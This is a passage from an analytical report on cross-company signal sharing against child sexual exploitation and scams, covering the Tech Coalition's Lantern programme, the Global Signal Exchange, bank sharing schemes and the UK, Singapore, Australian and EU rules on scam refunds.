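| of which account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| of which keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Accounts acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but reported acting against 69% fewer accounts. The Coalition notes that companies report outcomes voluntarily, so its figures are a minimum. Voluntary reporting does not explain the fall well, however, because 26 companies reported in 2025 and only 10 in 2024. A company that reported many actions in 2024 may have changed how it counts, but outsiders cannot check this because the Coalition publishes only combined totals.

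The kind of signal probably matters more. Account information, the kind that points most directly to a person, fell by 87%. Web addresses and hashes, which point to pages and files, made up 96% of signals in 2025. The mix of signals can't explain everything, because companies shared four times as many web addresses as in 2024 but acted on about 80% fewer.

Some of the signals were out of date. The Coalition wants companies to share more recent events, because an old signal may lead to an account that the recipient has already found and banned. The figures count only new action, so they exclude such matches. In one case, signals from Meta about a Brazilian teenager suspected of sextortion matched accounts that Roblox, a gaming platform, and Discord, a chat service, had already removed. The match confirmed that both companies had been right to remove them.

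Recipients may also have been unable to use so much information. Only five companies had connected their software to ThreatExchange by the end of 2025. Another 22 used its web interface, and four had not finished setting up access. Software can compare a million signals with a company's records overnight, but a small team searching by hand has to choose a few to check. In 2024 the Coalition said it preferred small, high-quality uploads to large quantities of data, but almost all of the growth in 2025 was in bulk material.

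It is also possible that 2024 was the unusual year. The Coalition's total for 2023 to 2025 is 164,575 accounts, which leaves about 31,000 for 2023, almost the same as in 2025. A single investigation can change a year's figures considerably. Meta says that during Lantern's pilot, the file-storage service MEGA shared web addresses it had removed for breaking its child safety rules. Meta searched for related activity and took down more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts, equal to almost a third of the accounts that all participants reported for 2025.

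A smaller test gives a better idea of how useful account information can be. One company noticed that offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling people which usernames to contact on another service. It sent the confirmed usernames only to that service, which investigated and acted against 73.5% of them. Most signals would probably lead to action less often, because these offenders had advertised where to find them. The Tech Coalition did not publish the number of usernames, and nobody can calculate the same percentage for Lantern as a whole.

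The Coalition plans to collect outcomes throughout the year instead of through an annual survey. It also wants to record matches with accounts that companies had already banned, and to encourage companies to share several signals about each offender. These changes would make it easier to tell whether a signal was wrong, late or about someone who did not use the recipient's service.

### How Meta's signals gave meaning to payments on Cash App

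Figures on closed accounts are weak evidence that anyone was protected, because an offender can open another account. The cases the Coalition describes are more informative, although it chose them to show Lantern at its best. One shows how a contact platform can help a payment company understand its own records.

Police asked Meta for information about a man suspected of producing and distributing child abuse material. Meta's investigators found attempts to arrange meetings with children in exchange for money, goods or services. The people involved included a mother and a babysitter who claimed to have abused children. Meta reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern.

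Block used the signals to identify 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. It closed the accounts, banned the users and reported them to the authorities. Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. The Tech Coalition says the payments would have been hard to recognise without Meta's information, which is plausible because they can look like ordinary payments, such as those to babysitters.

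The case is weaker evidence that sharing catches offenders who would otherwise escape. The police, not Lantern, started the investigation. They later confirmed that information from Meta had contributed to several arrests, but the Coalition doesn't report whether Block's 18 accounts led to any. Lantern's clearest contribution was to extend the case to a company that the police might have asked much later or not at all.

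In another case, Twitch, a livestreaming service, shared signals that helped Meta find, on its own service, a man who appeared to be sexually exploiting several boys, though Twitch had already reported the activity to NCMEC. Meta also found an Instagram account on which he posed as a teenage girl. British police later arrested him, and he was on bail when the Coalition described the case.

### The trial with payment companies

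Three payment companies took part in a trial that began in August 2024. Block and Western Union were in it from the start, and PayPal joined after Lantern participants noticed more PayPal usernames in sextortion schemes against children. Meta, Snap and MEGA supplied the signals, but only for cases they had confirmed involved money.

According to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, the three technology companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped to start 108 investigations by the payment companies, or about one for every 18 signals. This ratio doesn't measure accuracy, because several signals may concern the same offender and some offenders may not have been customers of any of the payment companies. Some investigations were still open when the Coalition announced the results. Others had led to reports to the US government, but the Coalition did not publish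 how many, or how many accounts the companies closed.

The most useful signals identified a confirmed payment with its date and amount. Payment companies often lacked the context to investigate anything vaguer. Providing that context without weakening privacy is difficult, since the most helpful context may be a private conversation. BSR had warned before the launch that companies might collect and share more personal communications to make their signals usable. Western Union still valued the signals it received, particularly on sextortion, because the police send it very few leads on that crime.

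Payment companies receive Lantern signals through a separate database and cannot see the rest of Lantern or send anything back through it. The Coalition describes this as one of the trial's safeguards but doesn't explain it in detail. Bank secrecy is a likely reason, since a signal sent to Meta about a suspicious customer could reveal that a confidential suspicious activity report exists.

Under this restriction, only a technology company can send the signal that starts an investigation. If Block notices that the 18 accounts have also received money from 40 other people, it can tell the authorities, but it cannot use Lantern to ask Meta whether those people are buying abuse material on Facebook.

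In 2026 the Tech Coalition opened Lantern to financial institutions in every country, after previously accepting only American ones. According to the Coalition's *Lantern expands to financial institutions worldwide*, new members will also only receive signals. The expansion will focus at first on companies that handle payments between individuals.

### What AI developers have added

Signals about AI-related abuse rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All 5,641 were web addresses that social media companies shared, and none came from a company in its role as an AI developer. Most led to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The increase is therefore some evidence about tools built for abuse, but almost none about the misuse of general models such as ChatGPT. Lantern's separate category of keywords and AI prompts also grew, but the Coalition doesn't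 show how many of its 32,729 entries were prompts.

An AI developer could supply different information. If a user repeatedly tries to make abuse images, the developer could share the user's email address, which the same person may have used on a social network. It could also share a phrase that offenders have begun using to avoid safeguards, so that other developers can add it to their own checks.

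OpenAI acted against users who tried to make or upload child sexual abuse material before it took part in Lantern. In *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it explained that it bans these users and reports them to NCMEC. If the person is using another company's app through the API, OpenAI tells that company and gives it a chance to ban them. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the company. This simple form of signal sharing along the supply chain reaches only OpenAI's own customers.

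The Tech Coalition planned a group for 2026 in which companies that offer AI services would work out how to share and use signals. Its *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the 35 participants. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* reported that OpenAI had begun exchanging signals through Lantern. The announcement gave no figures, so it is too early to judge what an AI developer adds to signal sharing.

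OpenAI also released a free tool that vetted organisations can use to detect abuse images, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. One early user, the AI company fal, found that 72% of the images flagged with high confidence were new abuse material. Because of the other 28%, a person still needs to check an image before a company shares a signal about whoever uploaded it.

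BSR reviewed the sharing of AI-related signals in 2025 and concluded that AI could increase the amount of abuse material and the number of offenders who are children. A 14-year-old who uses a nudify app on a classmate's photograph does serious harm, but a shared signal could lead every gaming and social network that receives it to close the child's accounts. Lantern's original rules kept information about child users out of the database. In 2025 the Coalition adopted a procedure for signals about children who are the main offenders. Companies must take extra care to confirm that sharing is necessary, and the Coalition helps them limit it to the company directly concerned. The change is reasonable, but it shows that a sharing scheme's boundaries can move within two years.

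### What the human rights assessment changed

The Coalition commissioned an assessment of Lantern, which BSR carried out between April and August 2023. BSR thought Lantern could fill an important gap, because offenders move between platforms while companies mostly work alone. BSR's main worry was that a signal loses its context when it leaves the company that created it, which makes wrongful bans more likely. A user banned by several companies would have to appeal to each one separately.

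BSR considered this risk greater for grooming than for abuse images, which are much more clearly defined. Some people have accused gay and transgender adults of grooming simply for discussing sexuality or gender identity with young people online. A company under political pressure could share signals about such conversations in the name of child safety. BSR also noted that relying on Meta's system might leave the Coalition with less control over its own programme.

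The assessment made 19 recommendations. In its Tech Coalition response, published when it announced Lantern, the Coalition said that it had implemented nine and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. Its later reports show what became of some of them:

| What BSR recommended | What the Coalition has done |
|---|---|
| Enforce participants' commitments through training and regular checks | Requires yearly training and a compliance review, and dropped one company after 2024 |
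| Prepare for government requests for data | Adopted a policy in 2024 of refusing requests where possible and disclosing the minimum the law requires |
| Add checks for high-risk signals | Introduced the procedure for children who offend |
| Consider admitting other industries, with care | Ran the payment trial, with a separate database and a further BSR review |
| Limit how long personal data stays in the database | Set time limits for each type of signal |
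| Investigate outside audits and access for trusted researchers | Promised in 2023 to explore both, but its 2025 report describes neither |

Government interest in the database was a realistic concern. In 2024, three participants told the Coalition they had received requests for information related to Lantern. The Coalition did not publish who made the requests or what the companies handed over.

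The most important gap is the lack of an outside audit of the signals' accuracy. BSR's reviews examine the programme's design and likely risks, but they don't test a sample of signals for accuracy. The Coalition checks whether companies have followed the rules, largely through surveys that the companies complete themselves. An auditor could check the evidence behind 1,000 account signals and publish the error rate without naming anybody.

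### Why the same system may work less well against fraud

Lantern's most common signals concern material that is plainly illegal. A known abuse image is illegal regardless of who sends it or what they say about it, so every recipient can interpret its hash the same way. In a scam, the evidence may be a bank account number or an invitation to continue a conversation on Telegram, neither of which is illegal in itself. The confirmed address of a fake investment site is almost as clear as a hash, but most of the evidence in a romance scam is more like evidence of grooming, which is harder to define.

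Child protection also has NCMEC to pass reports to the police. In one of the Coalition's cases, Meta found a 13-year-old Brazilian girl who appeared to have abused her infant sibling. It reported her to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Brazilian police reached the infant during a live call, apparently because of the NCMEC report, while the Lantern signals helped Discord ban a linked user and MEGA close four accounts. A fraud exchange without a body like NCMEC would itself have to send urgent warnings to the victim or the bank, and Lantern's mostly manual reviews were not designed to stop a payment that will leave in ten minutes.

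Few people contest Lantern's aim, and no participant gains by arguing that an abuser's account should stay open. Companies also don't have to settle who will repay a loss. In a fraud case, by contrast, a signal from Meta to a bank could later help a victim prove that Meta knew about the scam or that the bank ignored a warning. Some companies' lawyers advised against joining Lantern because of privacy rules, and they would have more to worry about if every signal could become evidence in a dispute over money.

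Companies may also disagree about what counts as fraud. Anthropic regarded the app studio's fake dating profiles as deceptive and banned its accounts, but a payment company might see only customers who had bought chat credits and received them. The payment company would need a rule on whose judgment to follow before it could act on Anthropic's signal.

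## What information sharing has achieved against fraud

Companies were sharing information about fraud long before Lantern began, and they now do so through dozens of schemes. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* calls the field "a hive of activity", but adds that no single exchange or industry has all the data. The main schemes differ mostly in who can join:

| Scheme | Who takes part | What moves between them |
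|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b) (US) | Banks and other financial firms that register with the Treasury | Details of suspicious customers and transactions |
| Early Warning Services (US) | Banks | The status and history of bank accounts |
| Cifas (UK) | Nearly 800 organisations in banking, retail, insurance and telecoms | Records of people linked to fraud, and scam web addresses |
| Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE) | Meta and banks | Banks' reports of scams that use Meta's services |
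| Australian Financial Crimes Exchange (AFCX) | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms | Scam reports, phone numbers and web addresses |
| Tech Against Scams Coalition | Meta, the dating company Match Group and crypto companies | Intelligence about scammers, and advice for users |
| Global Signal Exchange (GSE) | Technology companies, public bodies, payment companies and Cifas | Mostly web domains, with some email addresses, phone numbers and crypto wallets |

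### Banks that share with other banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act (2001) lets American financial firms tell one another about customers they suspect. A bank first registers with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, and checks that the other firm has registered too. If a customer sends $1,220 to a stranger, as in Date Bait, his bank can ask the receiving bank whether other unconnected people have been paying into the same account, and the receiving bank can answer.

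Under the law's safe harbour, neither bank is liable to the suspected customer for sharing the information, or for not telling them it was shared, if both banks protect it and use it only for permitted purposes. The law mentions money laundering and terrorism but not scams. FinCEN explained in 2020 that suspected fraud can qualify, because its proceeds may be laundered, and that a bank doesn't need firm proof before it shares.

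This protection resembles what signatories of the Industry Accord want, but it covers only firms with duties to prevent money laundering. Many crypto exchanges can register, while OpenAI, Telegram and Tinder cannot. The law also lets a bank ignore another bank's question.

A group of large American banks owns Early Warning Services, the company behind Zelle. Member banks send it information about customers' accounts, which another bank can check before opening an account or releasing a deposit. These checks work best against people who already have a record. Scam groups often collect money through mules, who lend or sell their bank accounts, and a first-time mule looks like any other customer to these checks.

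Small banks gain a lot from information-sharing schemes because they see so little fraud themselves. In 2024 the US Treasury suggested that FinCEN might support sharing fraud information so that smaller institutions could also benefit from new AI tools, according to Fintech Nexus.

### Banks that share with platforms

A bank often learns about a scam from the victim but cannot take down the advert or profile that started it. Meta set up FIRE to let banks pass on what their customers had reported. In a British trial announced in October 2024, NatWest and Metro Bank sent 185 web addresses, which Meta used to remove about 20,000 accounts connected with fake concert tickets. Meta also worked with AFCX, which Australia's largest banks founded, and reported removing about 9,000 pages and 8,000 fake celebrity promotions after 102 reports. The Edge Singapore reports that FIRE is expanding into Asia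 through FS-ISAC, a financial industry group that shares information about security threats.

Stop Scams UK brings together banks, telecoms companies and technology companies. It is best known for 159, a phone number that connects worried customers to their own bank. Westmore et al. (2022) wrote a report for its members on which data would be useful to share, what prevented companies from sharing it and how they could do so in practice.

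Canada's new Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange connects banks such as RBC and Scotiabank with the telecoms companies Bell, Rogers and Telus, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian telcos, financial firms launch shared fraud intelligence exchange*. Members share information only about confirmed fraud. This should reduce false positives, but a bank may not be able to confirm a romance scam until the victim recognises it, usually after the payment.

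The Tech Against Scams Coalition comes closest to covering the version of Date Bait that begins on a genuine dating app. Its founding members in May 2024 included Match Group, Meta, the crypto exchanges Coinbase, Kraken and Gemini, and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA). A scammer who met someone on Tinder, moved to WhatsApp and asked for cryptocurrency through Coinbase would use three services whose owners belong to the coalition. If he moved the victim to Telegram and asked for a bank transfer, only the first service would belong to a founding member. The coalition is also looser than Lantern or Section 314(b), since its founders described a place to exchange intelligence and good practice, without a legal safe harbour for doing so.

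### How the Global Signal Exchange works

The GSE is the largest attempt to connect these industries. Google, GASA and the DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit that studies the internet's domain name system, announced it in October 2024, and it formally opened in January 2025. Oxford Information Labs, a British technology research organisation, owns and runs it as a non-profit. GASA announced at the start that Google would fund it and also send and receive signals.

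At first the GSE concentrated on web addresses, IP addresses, and reports of scams and phishing, according to GASA's *The Global Signal Exchange*. It has since added email addresses, phone numbers and crypto wallets. Some of the newer signals come from scambaiters, volunteers who pretend to fall for scams to waste the scammers' time. The public also sends these volunteers screenshots of scams in progress. The GSE uses AI to pick out details such as the web address or phone number and turn them into signals.

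The DNS Research Federation contributed about 40 million domain signals to the pilot. The GSE held over 320 million signals from 32 providers by July 2025, according to Identity Week, and 1.2 billion by June 2026, according to PPC Land. Most concern the infrastructure of fraud, not its victims. In Date Bait, the addresses of "LoveCode" and "SexAction" would have been typical GSE signals, but the scammers' Telegram usernames and bank accounts would have been more useful for protecting a man already talking to them.

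Members can search the GSE's domain data through Compass, an AI tool that accepts questions in ordinary language. An analyst who finds a fake bank website could ask about its domain and see where it fits in the supply chain of fraud. The GSE also ranks domains, hosting companies and other providers by how much they enable fraud, so the analyst can see whether the same provider keeps appearing. Larger companies can import the data into their own software. Salivio (2026), in *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early*, reports that Microsoft has imported more than 20 feeds containing 160 million signals for its automated fraud defences.

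### What share of signals leads to action

The GSE's published results describe successes but don't include the overall share of signals that led to action. In the most detailed example, the UK's National Crime Agency shared only 87 email addresses and four web addresses. Google used them to find a group of Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network in West Africa, whose schemes included fake invoices and impersonating government officials. The case led to the disruption of nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026). Google also referred the case back to the agency for criminal investigation.

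That is roughly 550 accounts for each signal. The ratio shows how much a good lead can achieve when the recipient has a huge amount of its own data to search. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary signal is useful, because all 91 signals came from a police agency that had already decided they were worth investigating.

Salivio reports that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has contributed 180,000 signals linked to real cases and financial losses, and that other members have used them to find at least 80,000 more accounts, sites and other tools of fraud. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed over 30,000 fraudulent items from Facebook and Instagram using Singapore's signals alone.

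Dividing 30,000 by 180,000 does not show that one signal in six leads to a removal, because one signal can lead to hundreds of removals and many signals can concern things that do not exist on Meta's services. The two totals may also cover different periods. Calculating an action rate would require knowing how many signals a recipient checked, how many matched something on its service, and how many of those matches it judged to be fraudulent.

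The GSE's best-documented results come from Singapore's 180,000 signals, which public agencies had connected to real crimes. Those signals are only about 0.015% of the GSE's 1.2 billion. At Lantern, similarly, the number of signals tripled in a year while action against accounts fell. In June 2026 the GSE released tools that let members report automatically whether a signal proved correct and show contributors how useful their signals have been. If members use them, the GSE could eventually publish an action rate.

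### Whether AI developers contribute

No source describes an AI developer sharing signals with the GSE from its investigations of scammers who used its models. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, states that no AI model development firms belonged to any of the fraud information-sharing platforms covered by a 2026 survey. The term presumably refers to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also build models and take part in the GSE, but the published examples of their signals come from their email, social media and other services.

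OpenAI also has links to the GSE as a member of GASA and a signatory of the Industry Accord. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* reported that signatories would exchange signals with the GSE, though the Accord doesn't oblige them to.

OpenAI also helped GASA launch Scam.org, a website where people can check a suspicious message and get help after a scam. In *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Launches Scam.org with OpenAI and Key Partners*, GASA promised a reporting service that would feed into the GSE, and it has since announced that Scam.org has joined the exchange. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, told Fox News that people's reports could reach industry partners and perhaps the police.

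These reports contain what the public has noticed, whereas OpenAI's investigations can reveal victims who don't know they are being scammed. A man partway through the Date Bait scam would have had no reason to visit Scam.org, although he already appeared in the scammers' daily reports. Few victims report scams. GASA's survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets found that 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year and only 3% had reported one to the authorities.

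OpenAI does share some signals privately, as it did after the lead from WhatsApp in the Poipet case. AI developers have also joined sharing schemes for other kinds of harm. OpenAI takes part in Lantern, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among the year's new members of GIFCT, an industry body against terrorist content. A general unwillingness to join such bodies is therefore unlikely to explain the missing fraud signals.

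### The 2026 study of 37 platforms

The survey that found no AI firms among the members is the largest study of fraud-sharing platforms. Nick Maxwell's Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing programme at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, conducted it through interviews and workshops over more than a year. It covered 37 platforms on six continents, including Cifas.

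Maxwell reports that 91% of the surveyed platforms considered cross-border sharing of fraud risks "very important or essential". Some news reports said instead that 91% of anti-fraud leaders called it essential, which is a slightly stronger claim about a different group. Some platforms appear to have left the question unanswered, since no whole number out of 37 rounds to 91%, while 30 out of 33 does.

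Nearly all the surveyed platforms recommend sharing data across borders, but very few do it. Asked about international work, they most often said they had no significant cooperation or data sharing with foreign counterparts. Salv, an Estonian company whose platform was in the survey, adds that over 60% reported limited or no significant cooperation, and that only two of the 37 shared personal data across borders. Those two were its own Salv Bridge, which operates in the UK and the Baltic states, and NFCERT, which connects banks in Norway, Denmark and Iceland.

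Salv has an interest in presenting itself as one of only two, and the count probably depends on a strict definition. The National Crime Agency sent email addresses through the GSE, and these often count as personal data. But the main finding is believable because domains can cross borders fairly freely, while a suspect's name and bank account are much harder to send abroad and usually stay in one country. Romance scammers benefit from this, since the most useful evidence against them is often a person's account.

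The survey also had a commercial sponsor, Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud-detection services to banks and was one of the platforms surveyed. The sponsor would gain from a finding that institutions should share more, and people who run sharing platforms are likely to think sharing is important. Neither objection affects the finding that few of the platforms share across borders, because that finding reflects poorly on the platforms.

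Public authorities seem to do better. The OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds* found that 78 of its respondents worked with others in their own jurisdiction against scams and 53 worked across borders. But working together can mean just holding a regular meeting, and these figures do not measure how often anyone sent information in time to stop a payment.

### Counting signals and counting losses

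Most published results measure activity, such as signals shared, or a company's response, such as accounts removed. Neither measure shows whether sharing saved victims any money, and a company might have found the same accounts without the shared signals. Jorij Abraham, who heads GASA, argues in Amazon's *Building a United Front Against Scams* that the field needs to move from sharing intelligence to more solutions and action.

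Adding up figures from the GSE and FIRE could count the same removal twice. Salivio reports that Visa used the GSE to tell Meta about suspicious activity before the 2026 World Cup, and that Meta then removed a network of Facebook pages promoting fake tournament websites. PPC Land describes Meta using Visa's intelligence and FIRE to act against fake gambling sites with World Cup branding. The two reports may describe separate operations or the same one.

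Another World Cup result was that all 12 fake FIFA domains the FBI later named in a warning were already in the GSE's data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it doesn't show how many innocent sites the GSE's seven search patterns also picked out. A list of every new domain containing "FIFA" might have caught all 12 too.

A few organisations do publish figures for the money saved. *Cifas joins global fraud-sharing network in crackdown* (Tarre, 2026) reports Cifas's claim that its services helped businesses prevent more than £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025. This is an estimate of what fraudsters would otherwise have taken, and the businesses' other checks would have stopped some of the same applicants and payments.

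Salv's figures are closer to what victims care about because they concern recovered money. Its platform lets banks contact each other about particular cases, and Salv reports over 60,000 such exchanges among more than 100 institutions since 2021. About half of reported cases led to at least a partial recovery. One large Nordic bank's recovery rate rose from 10% to 80% after it started using the platform.

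The claimed eightfold improvement comes from Salv, which sells the platform, and is based on one bank before and after it joined. Its size also depends on which cases the bank counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank's customers lose $10 million and it recovers $1 million, or 10%. After joining, its customers lose the same amount, but it sends only the most promising $2 million of cases through the platform and recovers $1.6 million of that. The recovery rate on the platform is 80%, but if the bank recovers nothing else, its overall rate is only 16%. Salv does not explain which calculation the bank used.

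The Paypers includes a similar claim from another vendor, NICE Actimize, whose customers reported a 68% improvement in fraud detection and identified fraudulent recipients an average of 70 days earlier than with their own signals. The claim at least compares shared signals with a bank's internal ones, but it doesn't measure losses, and a bank could detect more fraud by flagging more people.

Singapore's work with a domain registrar, a company that sells web addresses, shows a similar problem with using shares to measure success. GovTech noticed that about 25% of the scam domains it found came from one Singapore-based registrar, and persuaded the company to check its customers' identities more carefully. According to GovTech Singapore's *How Jian Ming is tackling scams at their roots* (2026), the share fell to 5%. The registrar became less attractive to scammers, but if there were 1,000 scam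 domains both before and after, scammers were simply buying 200 of them from other registrars.

### Evidence with a comparison group

The best controlled evidence comes from older research on related problems. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore studied websites that were spreading malware. They sent detailed warnings about some sites, minimal warnings about others and none about the rest. After 16 days, 62% of the sites in the detailed group were clean, compared with 45% of those with no warning. Minimal warnings worked about as well as none.

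The detailed warning's effect is the difference of 17 percentage points, rather than the 62% a simple count would give, because many of the sites would have become clean anyway. The result also supports what payment companies in Lantern's trial reported, that a signal needs enough context for the recipient to act on it. But the experiment concerned websites, and many of their owners were hacking victims who wanted the problem fixed, so it cannot show how much money a warning about a romance scammer's bank account would save.

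*The Consequence of Non-cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008), by Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, compared the lists of fake banking sites kept by two companies that banks hired to remove such sites. Each company was often unaware of sites that others already knew about, and those sites stayed online longer as a result. The companies did not share their lists because they competed partly on how many sites they could find.

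Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of a modern fraud consortium. An exchange could run one without withholding warnings from victims for the sake of research. If 40 banks wanted to join and the exchange could connect only ten a month, it could choose the order at random and compare losses at the banks that had joined with those at the banks still waiting. The Aspen Institute also concludes that the field needs better measurement of what sharing platforms achieve.

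### Why companies share less than they could

Companies describe fraud in different ways, which makes their data hard to combine. Maxwell reports that countries often use different categories and formats. One bank might record a Date Bait payment as a romance scam and another as a fake hotel booking, so software looking for similar cases would miss the connection. Cybersecurity specialists have developed a common vocabulary for threats, and Maxwell suggests that fraud teams do the same. This will be harder for scams, because the correct label can depend on a conversation the bank has never seen.

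Another problem is that a company can take signals without giving any. The GSE encourages members with their own data to contribute, but Oxford Information Labs' *Terms & Conditions for Data Sharing and Use* (2025) does not require them to provide any. Contributors decide what to send and who can see it. These terms probably helped the GSE recruit companies quickly, since a member can join without first persuading its lawyers to release anything. But a contributor does the work of checking and sending signals, while much of the benefit goes to others. Requiring contributions could encourage companies to upload worthless data, so the GSE's new measures of usefulness may be a better incentive.

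The terms also leave the recipient to judge whether a signal is right. Oxford Information Labs does not promise that the data is accurate or up to date, and in most cases it limits either side's liability to £5,000 or less. This protects a non-profit that cannot check a billion signals. But recipients then have to investigate before acting, and one that doesn't may close an innocent person's account with little prospect that anyone in the exchange will pay for the mistake.

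Sharing is often too slow to stop the fraud it targets. According to Salv, Maxwell's survey found that the median criminal removed by one bank tries to open an account at another within nine days. A warning that reaches the second bank two weeks after the removal would come too late for at least half of these attempts. A warning to a victim who is about to make an instant payment has to arrive within minutes. In July 2026 the GSE was still finishing tests of a system that sends members new signals as they come in.

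An agreement to share data between two companies normally takes two years, according to Raúl Burgos, a security policy manager at Meta. He says the GSE avoids this delay because its members join under common terms. Privacy law also makes some banks cautious. In a survey for the fraud-detection company BioCatch, reported by FF News, 28% of British respondents named privacy rules as a barrier to sharing intelligence and 25% named the risk of a data breach. Yet 46% shared intelligence with other banks weekly, so the law evidently allows a good deal of sharing.

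Even a quick and accurate signal achieves nothing if the recipient ignores it. GASA reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and social networks, examined scam content that platforms had left online after someone reported it, and found that 86% of it broke the platforms' own rules. People who appeal are likely to have strong cases, so the figure overstates how often platforms are wrong, but it shows that some failures come from poor decisions rather than missing information.

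Gaps between industries are probably the most serious obstacle to sharing information about a scheme like Date Bait. Contact platforms and AI developers cannot use Section 314(b), and the GSE has mainly served technology companies. In May 2026 the GSE was still in talks with major banks and payment brands. Cifas joined in July, connecting its banking members to the GSE, but contributed only about 500 signals on the first day.

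Maxwell attributes much of this separation to incentives. The law makes banks, platforms and telecoms companies liable to different degrees, and the rules vary between countries. A bank that must refund its customers has a strong reason to ask a platform for signals, but a platform that pays nothing has much less reason to provide them.

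## What happened when laws moved scam losses to companies

Some governments have tried to change these incentives by making companies repay scam losses, or by penalising those that do too little to prevent them. Britain, Singapore and Australia have adopted such rules, and the EU is close to doing so. The rules differ on which companies must pay and for which scams. So far only Britain's rule has produced detailed results.

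### Four ways to divide the loss

Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to refund most customers who were deceived into making a bank transfer. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which Britain's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, sets out the terms. The victim's own bank normally pays within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money covers half. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and it may refuse a customer who did not take enough care. Neither exception applies if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

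The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities. It excludes payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between a customer's own accounts, payments for unlawful purposes and ordinary disputes with a seller. Before the rule, Britain had a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it returned 68% of what their customers lost, while the others returned 17%, excluding TSB, a bank with its own refund guarantee.

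Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of official guidelines that took effect in December 2024, covers a much narrower kind of fraud. It applies when a scammer poses as a real organisation, gets a customer to enter login details on a fake website and uses them to take the customer's money. Banks must, for example, send instant alerts, delay risky transactions after a login from a new device and offer a switch that freezes the account. Telecoms companies must block text messages that contain known phishing links.

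Suppose a customer loses S$10,000 in this way. If the bank failed in any of its duties, it pays the full amount. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. This order is simple to apply, but it weakens the telecoms company's incentive, because the company pays nothing for its own failure when the bank has also failed.

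Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The largest fines can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that broke its duties. The duties apply to an industry only after a minister has designated it. The government said it would begin with banks, telecoms companies and certain digital platforms, including social networks and messaging services.

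The Australian law also deals most directly with scam signals. Companies must pass useful information about scams to the competition regulator. A safe harbour protects a company for up to 28 days if it blocks something in good faith while it investigates.

The EU's Payment Services Regulation would make payment companies refund victims in full when the scammer posed as the payment company. The customer must report the fraud to the police and tell the company, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. An online platform that had failed to remove the fraudulent content after being told about it would then have to compensate the payment company. The law firm Freshfields notes that negotiators discussed wider liability for technology companies but dropped it.

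The EU rules are not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the member states' governments adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, after which Parliament still had to hold a second vote. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, which would be October 2028 if the EU published them in January 2027.

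| | UK | Singapore | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Applies since October 2024 | Applies since December 2024 | Law since February 2025, with duties starting industry by industry | Agreed text, not yet law |
| Who owes what | Sending and receiving payment companies pay half each, up to £85,000 | The bank pays if it failed a duty, then the telecoms company; otherwise the customer | Any covered company that broke its duties may owe compensation and a fine | Payment companies refund scams that impersonate them; platforms that ignored a report compensate them |
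| Main gaps | Payments abroad, to crypto exchanges or between the customer's own accounts | Every payment the victim made personally | Losses that happen although every company took reasonable steps | Most scams that do not impersonate a payment company |
| Romance scams | Yes | No | Yes, if a company broke its duties | Only if the payment company's fraud checks were inadequate |
| Information sharing | No general duty | No general duty | Companies must send scam intelligence to the regulator | Payment companies can share set types of data; other companies have weaker duties |
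| AI developers | Absent | Absent | Not among the first industries, but a minister could add them | No duties as AI developers |

### One Date Bait payment under each regime

The fictitious data-processing error in Date Bait cost its target about $1,220 (£910). How much he could recover would depend heavily on where he lived. Suppose he lived in each of these places in turn and sent the money by bank transfer to an account in the same country.

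In Britain he would probably get most of it back. If his bank deducted the full £100, he would receive £810, and each bank would pay £405. After the same deduction, a man who lost about £225, close to the illustrative average for this scam, would receive only £125. Neither man would receive anything under the rule if the scammers had told him to pay a foreign account or buy cryptocurrency.

In Singapore the framework would not apply, since he made the payment himself and nobody stole his login details. A separate law, the Protection from Scams Act, might have helped him before he paid. Since July 2025 it has let the police order banks to restrict a person's account if the police believe that person is about to pay a scammer, even if the person objects. An order could therefore have protected him while he still trusted the "receptionist", but only if somebody had already warned the police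 about him.

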